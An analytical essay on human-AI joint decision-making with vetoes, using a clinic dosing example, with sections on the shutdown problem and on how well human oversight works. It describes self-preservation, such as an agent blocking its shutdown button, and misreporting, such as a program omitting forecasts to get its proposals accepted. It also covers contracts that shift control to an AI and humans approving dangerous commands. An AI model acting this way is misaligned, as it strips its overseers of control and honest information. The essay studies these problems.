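Finding that a deal exists is also easier than choosing one. Let m be the number of patients who move from B to A, with all thirty moves to B going ahead. Then

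human's gain = 60 − m

AI's gain = 2m − 30

Both gain whenever m is between 15 and 60. The physician wants m near 15, while the program's score is highest at 60. The new utility function can't be used to choose m, because twice the physician's gain plus the program's gain is 90 for every value of m.

Wentworth raised this problem too, pointing out that utility functions have no common scale. Soares agreed that the members need something more, such as a shared idea of what is fair. For a simple game in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, Soares suggested the point halfway between each player's best and worst deals. On the ward, this makes m equal to 37.5 on average, giving the physician 22.5 and the program 45. The physician might prefer the coin toss, which could also be called fair because it doesn't change the number of patients on B.

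### Is one utility function too rigid?

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025 that a fixed utility function is a poor way to combine agents. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and they merge into an agent that maximises a weighted average of their utilities. Whoever has the larger weight gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent doesn't care who gets the cake, and the smallest bribe could make it give everything to one of them. They could toss a coin, but an expected utility maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its outcomes, and whoever lost would want to back out.

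The same problem arises in the ward. Giving the physician exactly twice the program's weight makes A and B tie. With slightly more weight on the physician, no patient moves from B to A, and the program ends up 30 below where it started. With slightly less, all sixty patients move and the physician gains nothing. The coin makes the deal acceptable to both, but it isn't part of the utility function.

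Ngo also objects that members have a reason to lie. Suppose the two have agreed to use Soares's halfway point, and the physician claims to value A at 1.5 when the true figure is 2. The physician now seems to lose 1.5 on every move to A, so the largest acceptable m appears to be 40, and the halfway point falls from 37.5 to 27.5. The physician's true gain rises from 22.5 to 32.5, and the program's falls from 45 to 25. The program can't misreport its own values in return if its score is open to inspection.

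Ngo would have the members bargain over how to make decisions, and choose a procedure under which honesty is each member's best strategy. For example, when one person cuts a cake and the other picks a piece, neither has to report a utility. The members could also divide decisions by type, with the program setting injection times and the physician choosing between strict and loose regimens. That arrangement would still work when a new drug came out, whereas a contract about A, A-minus and B would not cover the new drug.

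A veto is a procedure in this sense, although it doesn't always reward honesty, since the physician can sometimes do better by refusing A and waiting for B. However, procedures are harder to predict than utility functions. Ngo hopes that members who bargain well would form a "coalitional agent", Ngo's term for something with identifiable beliefs and goals of its own, but this is a hypothesis, and Ngo presents the ideas as half-formed.

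I find the cake argument convincing against the claim that members would choose to merge into one fixed utility function. It gives less reason to think that their preference gaps would remain, because members who divided up their decisions would give up some vetoes, and an observer could then find that many of the gaps had closed.

### Who would keep the members to the deal?

Both members have to accept some changes they would otherwise block. The physician must let about thirty patients move from B to A while believing that B is better for each of them, and the benefit goes to thirty other patients.

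For a trader this wouldn't matter, because losing one pepper today and gaining two tomorrow leaves the same person better off. But a physician has duties to each patient, and few patients would accept that a coin toss made their treatment worse so that someone else's could improve. The deal looks better if patients can agree to it before they know which group they will be in. A patient with a one-in-three chance of being on A-minus, and otherwise on B, gains a third of a unit on average by the physician's reckoning, but real patients already know which regimen they are on.

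Setting ethics aside, somebody still has to enforce the deal. The program's half is easy to enforce, because its developers can write the rule into the software and the clinic can check the logs. The physician's half is harder. A hospital could take away the physician's right to refuse when the coin comes up for A, but that right was the reason for involving a physician.

The deal might survive without enforcement if it goes on for long enough. Suppose that patients come in twos, one who could move from A-minus to B, followed by one who could move from B to A. The physician gains 2 on the first patient and loses 1 on the second. A physician who refuses the second move avoids the loss, but the program then goes back to blocking moves to B. If r is the chance that another two patients will follow, keeping the deal means losing 1 now and gaining an expected r/(1 − r) later. The physician should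 keep it if r is above one half.

So the deal can hold even if the physician has the right to withdraw at any time, as long as much of their work together is still ahead. It becomes fragile near the end, such as in the last week of a contract with the supplier. The deal also requires the program to detect when the physician has stopped cooperating and to distinguish that from a refusal on medical grounds.

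### Can the AI bargain?

The dosing program scores a regimen for one patient at a time. It doesn't enter into agreements or penalize anyone for breaking them. Two of Wentworth and Lorell's caveats to their argument, about myopia and instrumental value, are relevant here.

A myopic member never has a reason to accept a loss now for a gain elsewhere. The program as described is myopic. A planner trained on results over a year might not be, and people increasingly want AI agents to plan over long periods. In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth grants that it is easy to design a not-very-smart agent whose gaps are stable, but the hard part is keeping the gaps in a capable agent.

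The caveat about instrumental value applies when a member wants an option mainly as a step towards something else. The ward deal guarantees that 60 patients will be on B, but not which ones. If the physician wanted B for a further purpose, for example because certain patients were in a study that required it, a different 60 wouldn't serve that purpose, even though the total would be the same.

A more basic reason to doubt that this physician and this program would bargain is that the clinic could ask the developers to change the score so that the program recommends B for the thirty patients on A-minus. The physician would accept all thirty moves, keep refusing A for the other sixty patients, and gain 60. Any deal that benefits both members gives the physician less than 45.

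A human therefore has little reason to make concessions to an AI whose score they can change. Bargaining makes sense if someone else owns the score, such as a supplier with its own commercial aims, or if developers have trained an AI whose aims they can't reliably set. In the first case, the deal is really between two groups of people. In the second, the human would be relying on the AI to keep its half of the deal, and the training failure that made the deal necessary would also make it hard to check whether the AI was doing so.

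### Standing permissions and budgets

People who work with AI agents already give up some of their vetoes. A user of a coding tool such as Claude Code can approve a type of command once, and the tool will then run such commands without asking. Someone might also give a shopping agent $50 to spend as it sees fit.

Most of these arrangements are conveniences. If the user would have approved every command anyway, the permission only saves them clicks and leaves the pair's preferences unchanged.

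Other permissions cover things the user would have refused. Suppose a user would have turned down 5 of the next 100 commands but allows all 100 to save an hour of reading. The user trades some control for time, and the AI concedes nothing. Within the range of the permission, the pair adopts the AI's ranking.

A contract in Wentworth and Lorell's sense would require the AI to do something in return that lowers its own score. Suppose developers trained a coding agent only to finish tasks quickly, and a team lets it merge small changes without review as long as it writes thorough tests for large ones. Writing the tests slows the agent down, while merging without review speeds it up. The two sides have exchanged vetoes if the agent would have skipped the tests without this permission, but if it writes them because the team told it to, the team has only given an instruction along with a permission.

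Budgets are a little closer to the ward deal, which fixes how many patients are on B but lets a coin decide which ones. A user who sets a budget gives up the veto over each purchase and lets the agent choose what to buy within a total limit. But users can usually cancel a budget or a permission whenever they like, and the agent doesn't demand anything in return, so I would call nearly all current examples delegation.

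### Does the argument depend on the veto rule?

Thornley objected that the argument works only for agents that follow the myopic veto rule. Petersen made the same point in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, because an agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality can take the available gains and still keep its preferences incomplete.

This is a good reply for a single agent, since its designer can give it another rule. It helps the human and the AI much less, because their veto is part of the procedure. They can't adopt a rule that sometimes overrides it unless both agree to be overridden, and that agreement is already a kind of contract. Petersen seems to accept this, and describes collusion between members as the major initial hurdle for anyone who wants to create preference gaps by building an agent that way.

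Wentworth wasn't fully satisfied even about single agents. The preferences that designers give a decision rule may differ from those an observer would infer from the agent's behaviour. An agent might have gaps in the preferences its designers specified and still pay to switch between A and B as if it had none.

Petersen calls the worry that gaps will close over time "trammelling". An agent has to avoid options worse than those it has passed up, so fewer options remain open to it as it makes more choices. For example, a pair that gave up A for B and then refuses A-minus behaves as if it preferred B to A-minus.

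How far this can go depends on what the agent knows about its future choices. Petersen and Eric Chen argue that if it knows which choices may come up and how likely each one is, nothing closes later that its initial choice of plan hadn't already closed. They compare the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay.

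Wentworth replied that this moves all the trammelling to the first moment, because the agent picks a plan and from then on behaves like a maximiser whose preferences fit that plan. Petersen answered that if the agent faced the same choice again, it might pick the other option. It might even pick A if B were slightly improved, which shows that the gap remains. The contract on the ward, by contrast, turns the gap between A and B into a tie.

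Petersen relies on theorems for cases where the agent may encounter options it had never considered. The agent never has to close a gap when it discovers new choices but no new options. New options may close some gaps. But if the options are sorted into classes so that the agent can compare any two in the same class and no two from different classes, the rule will always leave it free to choose among at least as many options as there are classes.

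Without Q, which the pair can compare with every other regimen, the regimens form two classes, one containing A and A-minus and the other only B. A and B are the best options in their classes, and no sequence of choices will make Petersen's rule require one over the other, though the rule may come to require B over A-minus. These theorems don't cover chance events, and they apply only when the options divide cleanly into classes. The full set of four regimens doesn't divide this way, because Q is comparable with both A and B.

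Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, is less confident than Petersen and allows that agents facing a wide enough variety of choices would eventually behave as if their preferences were complete. Thornley also points out that an agent has a reason to protect its existing preferences, because losing them would make it worse at getting what it now wants, but no such reason to protect a gap in them. The same is true on the ward, where the physician wants patients on B and the program scores A higher, but neither gains anything from the disagreement itself.

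### What this means for shutting AI down

Thornley needs the gaps to last because they are the basis of a plan for AI agents that don't resist shutdown. An agent that earns money for its user could earn more by staying on, so it may have a reason to keep people away from the shutdown button. Thornley proposes training it to prefer earning $2 to $1 when shutdown comes at the same time either way, but to have no preference between any two futures with different shutdown times. It would then have no reason to pay to delay or hasten shutdown.

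These preferences are strongly incomplete. Let A be a long run that earns $2, A-minus a long run that earns $1, and B an early shutdown. By the contract argument, the agent could cause its own shutdown in some cases and prevent it in others, earning more without changing the overall chance of shutdown. One commenter on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* gives an example in which the chance of A rises from 10% to 40%, the chance of A-minus falls from 40% to 10%, and the chance of B stays at 50%. The people holding the button want to decide in which cases to press it, so an unchanged overall chance doesn't reassure them.

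Thornley answers with another rule, Timestep Dominance. The agent must prefer one action to another if it expects the first to do at least as well for every possible shutdown time and better for at least one. Suppose leaving the button alone earns 1 in the first period, with a 90% chance of shutdown right after. Blocking the button uses resources and earns nothing in that period, but cuts the chance of shutdown to 10%. An agent still running in the second period earns 2 more and then shuts down.

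| | Leaves the button alone | Blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Earnings if shutdown comes early | 1 | 0 |
| Earnings if shutdown comes late | 3 | 2 |

An agent that maximised its average earnings would block the shutdown button. An agent following Thornley's rule would leave it alone, because that earns more no matter when shutdown happens. Thornley argues that trammelling can turn a gap in an agent's preferences into a preference but can't reverse an existing preference, and here the agent already prefers not to interfere.

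The rule works only if interfering always deprives the agent of something it could have used before shutdown. The commenter who gave the probabilities worried that interfering might require no resources, or only ones that wouldn't matter until later. The commenter also doubted that training could produce a gap strong enough for an agent to refuse a huge gain on one side when it required only a tiny sacrifice on the other. Thornley and coauthors have since successfully trained simple agents to choose at random between shorter and longer runs, but these agents are much simpler than one that could make deals with itself.

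In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions whether the effort is worth it. Thorstad thinks the usual arguments that a catastrophic AI would be hard to switch off need more assumptions and evidence than their supporters have given, and that the technical solutions make AI systems considerably worse at their work.

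## What changes when the result of a proposal is uncertain?

Until now, each regimen has had one known value for the physician and one known score. On a ward, nobody knows how a patient will respond, so the physician and the program are choosing between gambles. Suppose for now that they agree on the probabilities and that each ranks gambles by expected utility. Under the veto, the pair then prefers one gamble to another only if the first has both a higher average value for the physician and a higher average score.

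### Every axiom but completeness

The pair's preferences are still incomplete, but they satisfy the other axioms, one of them in a weaker form. They are transitive for the same reason as before. They also satisfy independence, because mixing the same third possibility into two gambles adds the same amount to both averages. The difference between the averages shrinks but doesn't change sign, so neither member's preference between the gambles changes.

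Continuity is the axiom that weakens. A-minus ranks between Q and A, so the full axiom requires some gamble on A and Q to be exactly as good as A-minus. Suppose the patient gets A with probability p and otherwise stays on Q. The physician values this gamble at 2p and A-minus at 1, while the program scores them 4p and 3. The physician therefore prefers the gamble if p is above 1/2, and the program scores it higher if p is above 3/4. Between 1/2 and 3/4 the pair has a preference gap, and no value of p makes the gamble exactly as good as A-minus for both members. The pair still satisfies a weaker form of continuity. If it ranks one gamble at least as high as another as the probabilities approach a limit, it also does so at the limit.

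Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory of this kind, parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Aumann thought completeness was "perhaps the most questionable" of their axioms. In 2004, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, showed what such rankings look like in general. If a ranking of gambles meets the standard axioms apart from completeness, there is a set U of utility functions such that

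p is at least as good as q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U

where E_p[u] is the average of u under gamble p. This is an expected multi-utility representation, and it amounts to a committee whose members all maximise expected utility and must all agree.

Their theorem assumes that the outcomes form a compact space, such as all glucose levels between two fixed limits. In *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, Leonetti (2022) studied gambles that each have finitely many possible results. For these gambles, the theorem also holds whenever the outcomes can be put in a list, even an endless one, but it can fail when no list could include them all.

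The set of functions is unique, except that we can give a member's utility a new unit or zero point, or add a member whose utility is a weighted sum of the others', without changing the committee's preferences. So an observer who watched the pair choose between enough gambles could work out the numbers in both columns of the original table, not only their order, up to unit and zero point.

Leonetti also finds that if we keep independence but give up transitivity and continuity, the ranking corresponds to several groups, each of which must contain at least one member who approves. A ward where any physician on duty can approve a recommendation works this way. One physician might approve a change from Q to a second regimen, and another might approve a change from the second to a third, even though neither would approve a change straight from Q to the third.

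### Approving the plan or the result

Requiring unanimity over gambles has an odd consequence. Suppose a patient is in a stable state, Z, and a new drug would lead to X or Y with equal probability. In X, the patient finds the treatment easy but glucose control is poor. In Y, glucose control is tight but the patient is miserable.

| State | Human's utility | AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Z (status quo) | 1 | 1 |
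| X | 4 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 4 |
| Even gamble on X and Y | 2 | 2 |

Both averages are higher for the drug than for Z, so the program recommends the drug and the physician accepts. But the program would never recommend going from Z to X, and the physician would refuse to go from Z to Y. The pair therefore prefers the gamble to Z, even though it prefers neither of the possible results to Z.

It therefore matters whether the veto applies to the plan or to its result. Suppose the drug's effect shows within a day and the clinic can still return the patient to Z.

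| Who can reject the result | After X | After Y | Human's average | AI's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Stays on X | Stays on Y | 2 | 2 |
| Human only | Stays on X | Back to Z | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| AI only | Back to Z | Stays on Y | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Either | Back to Z | Back to Z | 1 | 1 |

If the AI recommends the drug, the physician does best when only they can reject the result, with an average of 2.5. The AI's average is then 0.5, less than the 1 it gets under Z, so a program that looked ahead would not recommend the drug, as with the first step of the plan that led through B to A. The physician would then get 1, instead of the 2 they could get by giving up the right to go back. A program that ignores later steps would still recommend the drug, and the physician would average 2.5.

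If a treatment is reversible, a veto over the plan tends to become a veto over the result as well, because a physician can't promise to leave a miserable patient on a drug. The Shanghai physicians reviewed doses every morning and never had to commit to more than a day of treatment. When a decision can't be reversed, as with surgery or money already spent, the only useful veto is over the plan.

### Negative dominance

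In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) formulates an axiom, negative dominance, that perhaps every agent should satisfy. Under this axiom, an agent prefers one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Any sensible theory of choice satisfies the axiom if preferences are complete.

In Lederman's example, a shopper wants more apples and more oranges but has no preference about certain trades between them, such as giving up two oranges for four apples, or two apples for four oranges. A coin toss between these two trades brings one extra apple and one extra orange on average, which the shopper would like. But the shopper will end up with only one of the trades, and they prefer neither to keeping what they have.

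It is tempting to blame the averaging across different fruits. Lederman shows that we reach the same result without it, using independence and the assumption that the shopper values gambles on a single fruit at their average:

1. A coin toss to win or lose four apples is exactly as good as no change, and so is a coin toss to win or lose four oranges.
2. By independence, a gamble with an equal chance of each of these four results is also as good as no change.
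3. Add four oranges to the result that loses four apples, and four apples to the result that loses four oranges. The gamble is now better than no change.
4. Two of the four results now gain four apples, and they lose two oranges on average. The other two gain four oranges and lose two apples on average.

By independence again, a coin toss between the two original trades is better than no change, even though neither trade is better than no change. Lederman would rather give up independence than negative dominance, and proves that a fairly strong theory without independence is consistent. But Lederman has not found a simple formula for such preferences, or a single idea that explains them.

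Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, would give up negative dominance. They compare a certain job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of vacation to a coin toss between a job with $100,000 and 55 days and one with $200,000 and 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and vacation in proportion to their amounts would choose the certain job. That person might choose it even if they had no preference between it and either of the other two jobs. Francis and Gustafsson think the amounts of money and vacation each choice brings are what matter, and that negative dominance puts too much weight on the overall ranking of the final packages.

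A pair of expected utility maximisers with the same beliefs satisfies independence, so it will violate negative dominance whenever it faces a gamble like the one on X and Y. A clinic could prevent this with an extra rule that lets the pair start a treatment only if at least one possible result would pass the veto by itself. In the example, that rule would leave each member worse off by 1 on average.

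But the case for the gamble is weaker for a pair than for one employee. An employee who gets only five days of vacation still has the larger salary. If the result is Y, the physician is worse off and only the AI's score has improved. The physician accepted that risk in advance, which is a good reason to let the result stand if the physician understood the odds.

### Agreement that comes from disagreement

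Now suppose the members' forecasts differ. The clinic is considering letting a patient manage their own doses for a month. If this succeeds, the patient will move to a looser regimen, which the physician likes better than the present one but the program scores lower. If it fails, the patient will move to a stricter regimen, which the physician likes less than the present one but the program scores higher. The physician thinks success is 90% likely, and the program's forecast is 10%.

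| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of success | 1 | −1 |
| Value of failure | −1 | 1 |
| Forecast of success | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Expected gain by own forecast | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The present regimen counts as 0 for both, so the program recommends the trial and the physician accepts. But whatever happens, one of them will end up worse off. They agree only because their forecasts differ. If they shared a forecast p, the physician's expected gain would be 2p − 1 and the program's would be 1 − 2p, which can't both be positive.

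Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls it spurious unanimity when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. The classic example is from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Two gentlemen agree to a duel at dawn. Each values winning at 1, dying at −5 and not fighting at 0, so each will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. Each thinks his chance is at least 85%. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society has no reason to favour the duel just because both men do, not that it should be called off.

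Such agreements also make it harder to treat the pair as one agent. Mongin describes a theorem about groups whose members differ in both beliefs and values. An expected utility maximiser that follows every unanimous preference of such a group must adopt the beliefs or the values of one member. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds a similar conflict for a broader class of preferences. So even if the physician and the program agreed on how to weigh their values, differences between their forecasts could still keep them from acting as one maximiser.

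Gilboa and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the group to follow its members only where they agree about the probabilities. The group's utility and probabilities are then each a weighted sum of its members'. With equal weights, the pair would put the trial's chance of success at 50% and be indifferent about running it.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) offers a test that a clinic could use. An agreement counts only if everyone would still want it under some shared belief. No such belief exists for the duel or for the trial. But suppose both members would gain if a treatment succeeded and lose if it failed. Their agreement to try it can pass the test even if they disagree about how likely it is to work, because both would accept it if they shared a high enough estimate of its chance of success.

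Mongin thinks unanimity can be spurious even if everyone knows what will happen. In one example, the people of a poor country all support a bridge to a richer neighbour. They all know it will end their traditional way of life and make life more convenient for the poor, but one group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second. On this view, many of the pair's preferences would be suspect, since the physician may like regimen A for reasons unrelated to the AI's score. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler object only to differences in belief, because at least one of two incompatible beliefs must be mistaken, while tastes can't be. Their view seems to suit the pair better, because if both members are right about what A does and both prefer it to Q, neither will regret the change.

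### Would sharing forecasts help?

Suppose the physician and the program disagree about the trial's chance of success only because they have seen different evidence. Both started at 50%. What the patient told the physician multiplied the odds of success by nine, raising the physician's estimate to 90%. The records available to the program divided the odds by nine, lowering its estimate to 10%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, they cancel out once shared, and both members return to 50%. Neither then expects to gain from the trial, so it doesn't go ahead.

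As Mongin notes, Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same probabilities can't end up with different ones if their current probabilities are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that both know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on.

Averaging the two forecasts can give a different answer from combining the evidence behind them. Mongin illustrates this with an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose 1% are white, and two people each draw a white ball in private and put it back. Each says there is a 1% chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even, because the other person probably drew black. The average forecast is also 1%. But someone who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even.

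Two members can also make the same forecast from different evidence. Suppose a rash has three possible causes, the physician has ruled out the first, and the program's data rule out the second. Each puts the chance of the third at 50%, although together they have enough evidence to be sure of it. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) calls this problem "complementary ignorance". *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) adds that a planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to check whether they agree may already know enough to pool their private information.

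Sharing information may not resolve a disagreement that doesn't come from differences in evidence. Two rational people may start from different probabilities and still disagree after sharing their evidence. A program may also be unable to revise its forecast in response to what a physician says. Sharing can also end a deal that one side wants. In the example, a physician who saw the 10% forecast might refuse the trial, which would eliminate an expected gain of 0.8 in the AI's score. A program that developers reward for accepted proposals could learn to omit such forecasts, so a clinic would benefit from requiring a forecast with every recommendation.

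### Deals that reward the better forecaster

People can also agree on a procedure because each expects to win under it. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a proposed amendment whose supporters and opponents each believe they make up more than two-thirds of the voters, so both are happy to adopt a two-thirds rule.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that an efficient contract between people with different beliefs tends to contain bets like this. Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

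No robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can match this. If Alice's weight is below 1/3, Bob gets the whole cake whatever its colour. Between 1/3 and 2/3 they split it, and above 2/3 Alice gets it all. Both can get 27 only if the weights depend on the colour.

Critch and Russell prove that this holds generally. A contract is efficient if no other contract would be better for one party and at least as good for the other, each judging by their own beliefs. After each set of observations, an efficient contract chooses the action that maximises

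w₁ × P₁ × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂ × E₂[U₂]

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities the two parties originally assigned to what has since been observed. E₁[U₁] and E₂[U₂] are their expected utilities, each calculated using that party's own beliefs. The party whose beliefs better predicted the observations therefore gains weight.

The weights can shift quickly. Suppose the human and the AI start with equal weights, and each day for ten days the human assigns a 60% probability to what happens and the AI assigns 80%. The AI's weight is then (0.8/0.6)¹⁰, or about 18, times the human's. If the AI forecast better than the human, such a deal would gradually transfer control to the AI's score, even over matters where the forecasts were irrelevant. The human would still sign because they would expect the weight to shift the other way.

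The human can avoid this by adopting the AI's forecasts where they are better. If both have the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so the weights stay fixed. The economist John Harsanyi studied this case, and the ninety-patient deal was an example of it. The human can therefore keep more say over values by deferring to the AI about facts than by insisting on worse forecasts. But the human would then depend on the AI for honest forecasts as well as for proposals.

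The theorem applies less directly to a pair that still has a veto, because it leaves out any control the parties have after the agent starts work. A physician who lost such a bet could start refusing proposals. Critch and Russell list this later control as a problem for future research. The theorem also assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs at the outset and has stopped revising its own in response to them.

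With an efficient contract, the pair could still be described as one agent. That agent would act as if it were unsure whether the human's or the AI's beliefs about the world were correct. It would care about the human's utility if the human was right and the AI's score if the AI was right. An observer who assumed that it gave these two goals fixed weights would think its values were drifting.

### When everyone gains from pooling beliefs

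Ngo's hope for a coalitional agent led to mathematics on when members benefit from merging their beliefs. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) models an agent as a set of probabilities, one for each outcome, that represents both what the agent predicts and what it favours. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. A member gains from joining a group if its average utility is higher when outcomes follow the group's probabilities than when they follow its own.

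The group can combine its members' probabilities by taking a weighted average, called linear pooling. In logarithmic pooling, it instead raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose two members with equal weight have these beliefs about a new drug:

| Outcome | First member | Second member | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
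|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side effects | 90% | 90% | 93.75% | 90% |
| Nausea | 9% | 1% | 3.125% | 5% |
| Rash | 1% | 9% | 3.125% | 5% |

On its own, each member has an average utility of −0.358. Logarithmic pooling raises this to −0.318 for both, because it moves probability from the outcomes they disagree about to the one they both think most likely. Linear pooling lowers it to −0.445. Both members can gain in this narrow sense from a pooled forecast that is less accurate than either of theirs.

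Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never benefit one member without harming another. They compare it to making a random member dictator, which is bad for anyone whose views are far from the dictator's.

If there are only two outcomes, even logarithmic pooling can't make two members with different beliefs both gain. Say the first member gives success the higher probability. The pooled probability of success is then lower than the first member's and higher than the second's, so the first gains only if it thought success less likely than failure, and the second only if it thought success more likely than failure. These conditions can't both hold, since the first member is more optimistic. The physician and the program, with their forecasts of 90% and 10%, would both lose from any such compromise.

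With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain from pooling beliefs, as in the drug example, but some groups have beliefs so incompatible that no choice of weights benefits every member. A member that is itself a group can also gain while some of the people in it lose. For example, if the human side of the pair were a hospital department, the department could gain from pooling its beliefs with the AI's while one of its physicians lost.

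## Do people refuse proposals in the way the model assumes?

The committee model assumes that the human knows what each proposal would do, refuses any that would make things worse than the status quo, and ranks the options the same way over time. The veto protects the human only to the extent that these assumptions hold. Suppose a physician prefers regimen B to regimen A, but approves switching a patient from B to A because the morning round is running late. The pair has then made a change that is an improvement only by the program's score.

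### How often people refuse

Coding agents ask for approval far more often than a dosing program does, and their makers can count how often users approve. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts that ask permission for a single action, such as running a command. They reject its plans much more often, at the 39% rate mentioned earlier.

Approving 97% of commands isn't careless if nearly all of them are harmless, and an AI can keep refusals down by not proposing what people would refuse. A better test is to slip in something people ought to refuse. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the tool in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

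Anthropic published these figures to support replacing manual approval with its own automated check. The testers had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than people at work, although they knew somebody was evaluating them. The drop during sessions may partly reflect a change in who was answering, since people who approve everything quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Even so, a human who lets through six out of seven dangerous commands is very different from the one the model assumes.

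People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking every step.

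That is plausible, but an interruption differs from the model's veto. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories. Interrupting also leaves the work half done, which may be worse than both the status quo and the finished result.

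Many users have given up the veto over some actions through the standing permissions described earlier. By Anthropic's August figures, 62% had used a mode that skips permission prompts or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. Since mid-August 2026, a second AI program has judged each action by default in new sessions on individual and team plans. That program blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study. The human can still reject a plan in those sessions, but for most single commands, both members of the committee are now programs.

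### When the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of the bias in pathology, describes a strict way to measure it by counting the cases where a person first judged correctly and then accepted a wrong output. This count leaves out people who would have been wrong anyway.

Researchers have looked for this kind of harm among doctors in several trials. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians diagnosed written cases. Systematically biased AI recommendations made the clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning didn't remove the effect.

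A trial in lung pathology found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists reviewed cases with and without an AI's help. Their accuracy fell after they saw its output in 32 observations (0.6%), and only 12 of these met the study's strict definition of adopting the AI's mistake. But the AI was wrong in just 120 of the 5,264 observations, so a pathologist who always agreed with it would have been wrong 2.3% of the time. By the strict definition, pathologists adopted the AI's mistake in a tenth of the observations where it made one.

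This makes automation bias hard to notice when the program is good. A better program leaves fewer harmful approvals to count and gives people less practice at refusing.

### Does the human's check improve the result?

If people mostly refused bad proposals and accepted good ones, a human and an AI together would do better than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues tested this in 2024 by combining 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with losses in tasks that required a decision and gains in tasks that involved creating content. When the human was better alone, the combination usually beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a human usually made the result worse.

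Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates the work with many more results, including some on generative AI. It measures each effect as g, the difference between two averages, expressed in standard deviations.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human with AI, against human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Human with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

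The second comparison in 2026 uses 171 results and has a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18, so the newer systems haven't removed the loss. Similarly, *AI Consilium* describes three randomised trials, two by Goh and colleagues and one by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians with a language model did not clearly outperform the model alone. In one of these trials, physicians with the model did better than those without it but took longer.

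These averages count against the veto as a way to catch errors, but they are less informative about the veto as a way to protect preferences, because the experiments score each decision against a correct answer. A physician who refuses A because the patient would hate it may score badly on time in range and still behave exactly as the committee model predicts. The physicians in such trials could also write any answer they liked, which gave them more ways to go wrong than a right to refuse would. The results in *AutoAnalysis* also vary a great deal, and more than 90% of the variation comes from real differences between studies, so some arrangements may work much better than the average.

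In the Google DeepMind paper *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by an AI were accurate. They also built an AI to do the same job. For each sentence, it searched the web, chose evidence and gave a verdict up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and individual people on 75.1%. The majority verdict of several people was right on 80.6%. The researchers then let the AI decide wherever its confidence was above 62% and gave the other 280 sentences to people. On those 280, the AI was right on 60.5% and the people's majority on 71.3%. Dividing the sentences this way raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, higher than the AI or the majority achieved alone.

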